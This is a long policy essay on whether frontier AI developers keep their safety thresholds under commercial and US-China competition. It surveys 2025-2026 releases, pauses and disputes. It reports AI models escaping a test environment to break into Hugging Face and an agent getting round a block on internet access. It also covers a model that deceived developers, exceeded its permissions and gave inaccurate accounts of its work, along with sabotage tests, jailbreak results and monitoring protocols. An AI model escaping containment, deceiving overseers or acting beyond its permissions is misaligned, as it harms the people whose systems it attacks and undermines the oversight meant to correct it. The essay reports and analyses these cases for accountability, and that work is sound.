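A closed Chinese model with weak safeguards would give criminals one more service to try to misuse. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and these models are often cheap to run. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress.

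Open-weight models can already build cyberattacks. When software developers publish a fix before users have received it, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. But attackers can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can rebuild its systems.

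AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On the 2026 figures, the lag is four to seven months. A developer that gives a dangerous model only to trusted defenders uses that time well. If it instead releases the model publicly with inadequate safeguards, attackers get the ability months earlier than they would have from a Chinese open-weight model.

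The case for withholding a model weakens once a comparable open model is released, for the reasons developers give for their marginal-risk clauses. The developer should compare its model with one that people can already download, because a forecast that China will publish something similar next spring doesn't make its own model less dangerous this autumn.

Some Chinese models are closed, and Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed. Some American companies also release open models. OpenAI has published the weights for gpt-oss, and Google has published those for Gemma 4.

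### What Chinese developers have promised

In China, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework's two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before the developer continues. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework prescribes benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to check for this.

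The two lines come from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed adding the yellow line to policies like Anthropic's. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing. The line therefore provides the kind of safety margin that Raman and colleagues recommend, although a benchmark of biological knowledge can't show how much a model actually lowers the barriers.

The laboratory also applied the framework in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which evaluated frontier models in seven areas of risk and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. These results date from July 2025, and models' hacking ability improved so much in the following year that the cyberattack result is now weak evidence about current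 Chinese models.

The framework is not binding, and the laboratory isn't one of the companies competing to sell the best model. Chinese companies have signed their own commitments, which call on them to assess the risk that people will abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The wording resembles part of the Seoul commitments but specifies no level of risk at which a company must stop.

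Zhipu (Z.ai), the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, had already promised to set its own threshold for intolerable risk. In November 2026, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI produced a *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai, which makes some of the most capable open-weight models in the world. The test of Z.ai's commitment will be whether it ever keeps a model's weights private because of what its own staff find.

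The Chinese state regulates AI services more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for public services that could influence public opinion. The measures cover content and data more than weapons or loss of control, and they don't apply to models a company develops without offering a service to the public in China. They are therefore poorly suited to stopping someone abroad from downloading a model and misusing it.

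### What Chinese developers have done

The evidence on compliance is thin, and some of it comes from a competitor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about the contest with China, says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by CAISI, the American government's evaluator, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

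Anthropic would benefit if customers and politicians distrusted Chinese models, and CAISI is part of a government that wants America to stay ahead. However, British tests had similar results. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking, it found that their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals. In the joint tests of Kimi K3, the safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks.

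There is therefore good evidence that recent Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards against hacking. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the country and how much from the open weights, since anyone can also remove the refusals from an open-weight American model. The Next Web says that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models so far.

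The evidence is weaker for loss of control. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that American developers have not solved the problem. Chinese companies may also be changing their approach to safety. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up an "Alignment & Preparedness" team in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A new team proves little about future releases, but American developers should not assume that Chinese safeguards will stay as they are.

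### Whether going first helps

Anthropic gives the most developed case for an American lead. It argues that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them, and that the Chinese government would use such systems for repression, hacking and war. Anthropic thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 with tighter controls on chips and distillation. It also says a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate.

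Mythos Preview is Anthropic's best example of why it matters which country develops a model first. If a Chinese company had built it first, Anthropic says, the Chinese government would have had first access to its hacking abilities. Instead, Anthropic's partners used them for defence, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

This supports being the first to have a dangerous capability, but not being the first to release it to the public, since the partners got the benefit while the model was still restricted. The security reasons for wanting a lead generally concern what American companies and their government can do with a model, and a public release adds little to that. A release brings in money for the next model, so a very long restriction could eventually end the lead. But this only affects how long a company can wait, and the company would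 have to show that its finances depended on releasing this particular model.

The value of the lead is disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country could be ahead on some abilities and behind on others, for a few months or for years, and Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant.

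### Information and enmity in races between states

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study states that can gain speed by giving up safety, and that may or may not know one another's capabilities. Learning those capabilities gives states less reason to cut corners if the gap between them is wide, but more reason if it is narrow. Races also tend to be more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

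The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate the effects of information. In this example, two states have the maximum enmity of 1, and the leader has a capability of 0.9.

| What the leader knows | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | 0.45 | 55% |
| The rival's capability is 0.2 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The rival's capability is 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |

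In this version, learning about the rival makes the leader safer only if the rival is less than half as capable as the leader. Averaged over every possible pair of states, the gains and losses in safety cancel. The United States and China already know roughly where they stand from public benchmarks, and a lag of a few months is more likely to feel like a close race than a safe lead.

This seems to support Anthropic's plan to widen the gap, but whether export controls make the race safer also depends partly on how much hostility they create, and nobody has a good measure of that. When both sides' capabilities are known, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the two sides. A lead of 0.1 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.2. If restrictions on China doubled both the lead, to 0.2, and the enmity, to 1, the safety level would still be 0.2.

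How well rivals can monitor each other also matters. Fudenberg and Koh find that the race turns into a war of attrition when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits and companies can see only imperfectly whether a rival has stopped. Each company then keeps going and hopes the other will quit first. This is probably a worse problem between two governments that distrust each other than between two companies in San Francisco.

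### The politics of the argument

President Trump goes furthest in citing the rivalry as a reason not to slow or regulate AI. In September he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In Shenzhen in November he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he conceded that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. Yet his government licenses some sales of advanced American chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Those sales are hard to reconcile with the view that protecting the American lead rules out safety regulation.

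Amodei wants both AI regulation and an American lead over China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked the government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety, as the last of three steps towards slower development.

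Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the first half of this plan by saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a version of the Global Times coverage from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Anthropic argues that China will negotiate more seriously when America is far ahead. That may be right, but a country that is behind may also refuse to sign an agreement that would keep it behind.

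Other critics see commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is already winning the race it wants to slow down. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing was "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese open-weight models are undercutting American companies. She believes the companies also have genuine safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also accepts that many of the concerns are sincere but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

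The evidence for the lags and the weak Chinese safeguards doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because government institutes have tested the models themselves. The claim that everyone benefits from an American lead is much harder to test, so the financial interest of those making it is a good reason to ask for more evidence.

### The US and China dialogue

Despite their rivalry, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China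 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods could help with thresholds by making it easier for each government to interpret the other's claim that a model was safe. But neither the September announcements nor Bessent's speech committed either country to hold back a dangerous model.

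Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, so neither side has a text it could hold the other to.

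## What developers did when models reached their thresholds, 2025 to 2026

If the argument from competition is right, then when a model reaches a threshold and its developer would lose customers by waiting, the developer will release it anyway or find a reason why its rule doesn't apply. Developers faced that choice, or something close to it, about ten times between May 2025 and November 2026.

Frameworks such as OpenAI's allow the release of a model that is over a capability threshold if the safeguards are good enough, so such a release doesn't by itself confirm the prediction. A developer breaches its rule if it leaves out a safeguard the rule requires or releases a model whose remaining risk it judges too high. No developer admitted to either in the cases below, so anyone alleging a breach has to compare what the rule required with what the developer did.

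| When | Model, and the threshold at stake | What the developer found | What it did, and how long it waited | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: help with known biological and chemical weapons | Could not rule it out | Released it with Level 3 safeguards; no announced delay | OpenAI was preparing safeguards for its own High level in biology |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: High, biological and chemical | No definitive evidence, but treated it as High | Released it with High safeguards; no announced delay | Anthropic had been selling Opus 4 for two months |
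| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Released it with new safeguards; no announced delay | Anthropic was competing for the same programmers |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: no formal threshold for hacking | Could find software flaws autonomously | Gave it only to partners; the public got Fable 5 about two months later | GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack that month |
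| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an export-control order, not a company threshold | Received no details of the government's concern | Disabled both models for everyone; Fable returned within a month | OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in July |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model: Critical, cybersecurity (alleged) | Rated Sol High and did not designate the other model Critical | Stopped some research that used tools, then paused some training for two weeks | Fable 5 was back on sale |
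| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out", then Critical | Paused part of the work; released it 27 days after the first warning, with restricted hacking functions | Anthropic, Meta and Google released models in the same week |
| September 2026 | An internal OpenAI research model: no capability threshold | It got round a block on internet access | Halted training and tool use for its most capable models, with no end date | Google was about to introduce Gemini 4 |
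| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra: OpenAI's standard for a model's behaviour | More deceptive than the previous version | Shelved the October release | Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon days later |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model: a higher security standard before training | No incident | Moved the start of training from November to January, at least six weeks | Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks |

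### Treating doubt as a crossing

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it said it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. But unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out, so it applied the Level 3 safeguards. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had announced in June how it would prepare for models at that level, which gave it time to build the safeguards before it needed them.

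Neither threshold stopped a release, but both changed what the companies released. These cases are weak tests of the argument from competition, because a developer that already has the required safeguards gives up little by using them. It pays for some extra computing, and its filters block some biologists' legitimate questions, but it still launches the product.

OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. Its paper *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, became the first model OpenAI treated as though it could reach that threshold.

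OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains the decision. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each attack had required skill at finding exploitable flaws, the ability to carry an attack through to its goal, and consistency. It tested for each ability separately, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

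The model improved most on simulated networks, passing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's eight. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, which is a sensible rule for detecting danger but gives little information about reliability. The model solved none of a harder set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular. OpenAI considered good results on its own three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it described the classification as a precaution.

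Even with the safeguards, anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced hacking abilities by default. OpenAI monitored this use, required frequent users to verify their identity, and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. It could therefore take the precaution without withdrawing the feature that made the model attractive to programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also set aside $10 million in credits for people building cyber defences.

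### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place a safeguard its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). When OpenAI widely uses a model rated High in cybersecurity inside its own organisation, the framework calls for protection against misalignment. This is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides what it can do.

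OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified it in the system card. On its reading, the extra protections apply only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, but that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

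OpenAI treated the two abilities inconsistently. It assumed the model might be dangerous at hacking because its tests could not rule that out, but it assumed the model fell short of the autonomy threshold even though it admitted that its tests for autonomy were poor. The system card also describes the model's performance on the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Improved autonomy isn't necessarily enough to pass a threshold, but the description seems to conflict with the claim that the model had not demonstrated any long-horizon autonomy.

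Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested how well GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage another model's training in a simple simulation. When told to do so, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor, and beat human practitioners. Apollo found low rates of deception when it had not told the model to deceive. But it warned that the model's skill at sabotage could weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy.

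The Midas Project's reading of the framework seems better, since the requirement for High models doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also thought the text was clear. Even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI could have amended it before the launch instead of explaining it in a document released with the model.

Whether OpenAI broke the law is unresolved. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, and a violation can cost millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

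Nolan describes the release as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. Competitive pressure could therefore explain the release, but so could the simpler possibility that OpenAI wrote an unclear rule and sincerely preferred the convenient reading. The case shows how competition could weaken a threshold without anyone deciding to break it, because a company in a hurry has less reason to choose the stricter reading of an ambiguous rule.

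### Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic gave up more when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to partner organisations in April 2026. The capability thresholds in its safety policy did not require this, because none of them concerned hacking. Anthropic did not have a long lead over its competitors either, because GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated attack that month. The public had to wait until June for a next-generation model, Claude Fable 5.

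This limited release is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a company always sells whatever it has, but it doesn't prove Anthropic's motive. Partners who repair famous software are good publicity, and a company short of computers might limit access to an expensive model anyway. Anthropic's stated reason still makes sense without these other motives, because the partners' head start would have been worth much less if attackers had received the model on the same day.

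The suspension of Fable 5 was different because the company did not choose it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

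Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the request came in a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, although the headline attributes it to the White House. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The legal basis was export control, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

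The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government thought it had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. If so, its concern was residual risk. But the government did not name a threshold, so neither Anthropic nor its rivals could learn from the order how strong their safeguards needed to be.

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the order was based on safety. The order does show that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours. Acting against one company also has a drawback, since Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI or Google while Fable was unavailable.

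### Did the Hugging Face attack cross OpenAI's Critical threshold?

In July 2026 OpenAI faced another allegation that it had ignored its own framework. Its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several experts thought the incident met the definition of Critical. If it did, OpenAI had to stop developing the models until it had specified good enough safeguards.

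They pointed out that the models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face over several days without anyone guiding them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework would put the models at Critical. But he also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack included the most severe kind, which give an attacker deep control of a computer.

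OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached Critical. On 7 August it said it had assessed Sol as High, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it evidently did not apply that label to the unreleased model. It has a respectable argument, because breaking into one company isn't the same as finding exploits in "many" hardened systems. But a model can also meet the definition of Critical by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and that criterion is harder to dismiss. OpenAI decided what its own threshold meant after an incident that embarrassed it, and it did not publish a detailed answer to the people who disagreed.

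The incident also reopened the earlier dispute. OpenAI had said in February that it did not need the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face attack clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later said that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack, which means the company already had them and did not apply them to its own test.

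Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused all use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

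### Astra from August to September

By then OpenAI was also worried about Astra, which was not involved in the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

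On 18 August OpenAI announced that its largest planned training run remained on hold and that many other Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. This is some of the best available evidence that a frontier developer will accept costs and delays for safety during a close race, although the figures are the company's own.

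In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The changes it described would all make the framework stricter, and two weeks later it still judged Astra by the old wording. Changing a rule while judging a model under it looks suspicious, especially because OpenAI had just faced two allegations of ignoring the rule, but the suspicion would be more justified if the final text relaxed the requirements for a Critical model.

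On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have leaked into its training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on the new test, and found and used two unknown flaws while taking it. It also went from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine.

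OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, on 3 September. The public version refused advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. These limits were much stricter than in February, when anyone who logged in to use GPT-5.3-Codex had its advanced functions by default.

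It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at Critical. The company never stopped all work on Astra. If the duty to halt begins only when OpenAI formally designates a model as Critical, the company had specified its safeguards by then and didn't have to halt. But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached a level when it couldn't rule that out. By that standard, the duty began on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that the security requirements it announced that day were the safeguards it had to specify, and that it paused everything that didn't meet them. Both readings are reasonable, but OpenAI would have done better to choose one before it had a model to release.

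The release was not a clear breach, because OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The evidence for that conclusion is more mixed than the September announcement suggested. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because the model made no attempts on the tempting targets in its tests. But in simulations AISI ran before the release, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain, slipping harmful code into software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

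Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's finding that Astra sometimes invented fake identities to deceive software developers. In some tests it kept attacking after being told that any unlisted target was off limits. Sometimes it concluded that an action was outside its permission but went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

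OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be accurate, because their tests tried to elicit bad behaviour in different ways. But the difference between them means that the absence of bad behaviour in one kind of test was weak evidence of how the model would behave in others. The safety of the release therefore depends more on the monitors and filters, which AISI had switched off for these tests.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first public warning about it. The delay was not trivial, since it was a little over half the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when the model would have come out otherwise. Anthropic, Meta and Google released their models the same week. That timing would be expected if competition influenced the release, but OpenAI had also just finished the safeguards it said it was waiting for.

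The August pause shows that OpenAI will slow down when its own models threaten the company, but it may not do so when they threaten mostly other people. A model that attacks outside companies during a test exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its own systems. In the two-developer game, the developer bears a large share $k$ of this kind of harm and so has a strong reason to hold back. If a customer used a model to make a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on strangers, so the developer would have less reason to hold back.

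### The halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access during a training run exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

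The monitors raised the alert within OpenAI's target of 30 minutes, but staff responded more slowly than the company had planned for serious cases. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. It isn't known whether this alert had that priority. If it did, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours, a month after announcing it.

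OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and halted work on its most capable models until it had better protections. Reports differ on how much it stopped. Mint describes a halt to training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes a temporary halt to training on tasks that involve external tools. OpenAI still launched new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, that same week (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

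Three days after that disclosure, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra had not caused the September incident, but in internal tests it sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools unsafely, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

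Jain explained that users want a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may also exceed limits it should stay within. This trade-off is close to the one in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each gain in safety reduces performance. OpenAI chose safety days before its competitor Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence in this period against the claim that competitive pressure always leads developers to release their models. Its developer had a finished or nearly finished flagship, a launch date and a developer conference the next day. The model had failed a standard for how a model behaves. No capability threshold required the developer to withhold it, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale at the Critical level.

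OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, though. It had released GPT-6 Astra under four weeks earlier, so customers who wanted its best model could still buy that one. A model that lies about its work is also a bad product, and Tsoy's market analysis suggests that customers will push developers to fix this kind of fault. After a summer of incidents, another one would have been especially damaging. By 1 December AISI was already reporting results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI kept its place in the market and lost only one version and perhaps a month or two.

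Safety and commercial interest both favored the same decision here, and nobody outside the company can tell which one led to it. A better test would be a model that obeys its users perfectly, that customers badly want, and that would help some of them build a weapon. None of the shelved or delayed models fits that description.

### Hurried tests and late documents

A company under pressure to release a model can test less instead of breaking a threshold. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025, and published its model card, which summarises the safety evaluations, about three weeks later. Google had signed the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to assess a model before deployment. It may have done the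 tests on time, but publishing the model card late kept outsiders from checking them before the release.

Developers published documents sooner in 2026, but outsiders still had little time to respond to them. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex at launch, so critics first saw its new interpretation of the autonomy condition when the model was already on sale. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model was Critical, but it kept the details of its alignment tests for the system card at launch. AISI's figures on Astra's unauthorised attacks came out 25 days after the release. Customers did not know about them before then, although OpenAI may have, since AISI tested the model before release.

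OpenAI also reached its first verdict on Astra quickly, after a few days of tests. The short testing period counted against release, because the company treated its uncertainty as a reason to hold back. Short tests do the most harm when a developer assumes that a danger it hasn't found doesn't exist. OpenAI made a similar assumption about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, and at Hugging Face, where it had underestimated the model and left it unmonitored.

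This evidence supports the argument about competitive pressure better than any of the releases does. Thorough tests take weeks, the lead changes about every seven weeks, and companies have little reason other than haste to finish a safety document after the product. But the evidence is patchy, because the Financial Times relied on people who had reason to be unhappy with the company, and some of the shorter tests may have been more efficient.

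### Anthropic's delay and Google's autumn

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the decision.

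The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was also transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will postpone training again if the improvements aren't good enough by January, and that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use the model for research that would make the next generation more capable.

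Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer required it to do any of this. The company had dropped its pledge to pause because rivals might go ahead, but nine months later it delayed a model even though they were doing so. The delay counts against reading the policy change as proof that Anthropic would never slow down alone. It also suggests that a company's written rules are a poor guide to what it will do, since it may be more cautious than they require as well as less.

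Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay hurts Anthropic less in the short run than withholding a finished product would. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and starting training later means a later model some time in 2027. Outsiders also cannot verify that training would otherwise have begun in November. Large training runs slip for many reasons, and a company that had to wait for computers or a better design could truthfully mention the safety work it did in the meantime. Moving 100 people off work on more capable models is harder to explain that way, and is probably better evidence that Anthropic is giving something up.

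Google announced Gemini 4 Neon at the end of autumn. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* emphasises that the model finishes complex work quickly and ranks third on a widely used index of model capability.

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that only a limited number of organisations can use Argon, the most powerful of the four models, and a cybersecurity version of Neon, through Google's Fairwind Program. Google said that the public version of Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon. OpenAI followed the same pattern with Astra, and Anthropic with Mythos.

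Nothing in these reports suggests that Google crossed one of its own thresholds without safeguards. But its releases suggest that holding a model back carries a competitive risk. Google kept releasing models while OpenAI shelved one flagship and Anthropic prepared to delay another, so customers tired of waiting could switch. Anthropic will have to weigh that risk in January, when it decides whether its safeguards are ready or it should wait longer.

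## How thresholds could hold when developers compete

A developer can hold back a dangerous model more easily if its rivals do the same, if releasing the model would cost more than it earns, or if a public authority can stop the release. By December 2026, companies and legislators had proposed all three kinds of remedy, and several were already law.

### A common measure of capability

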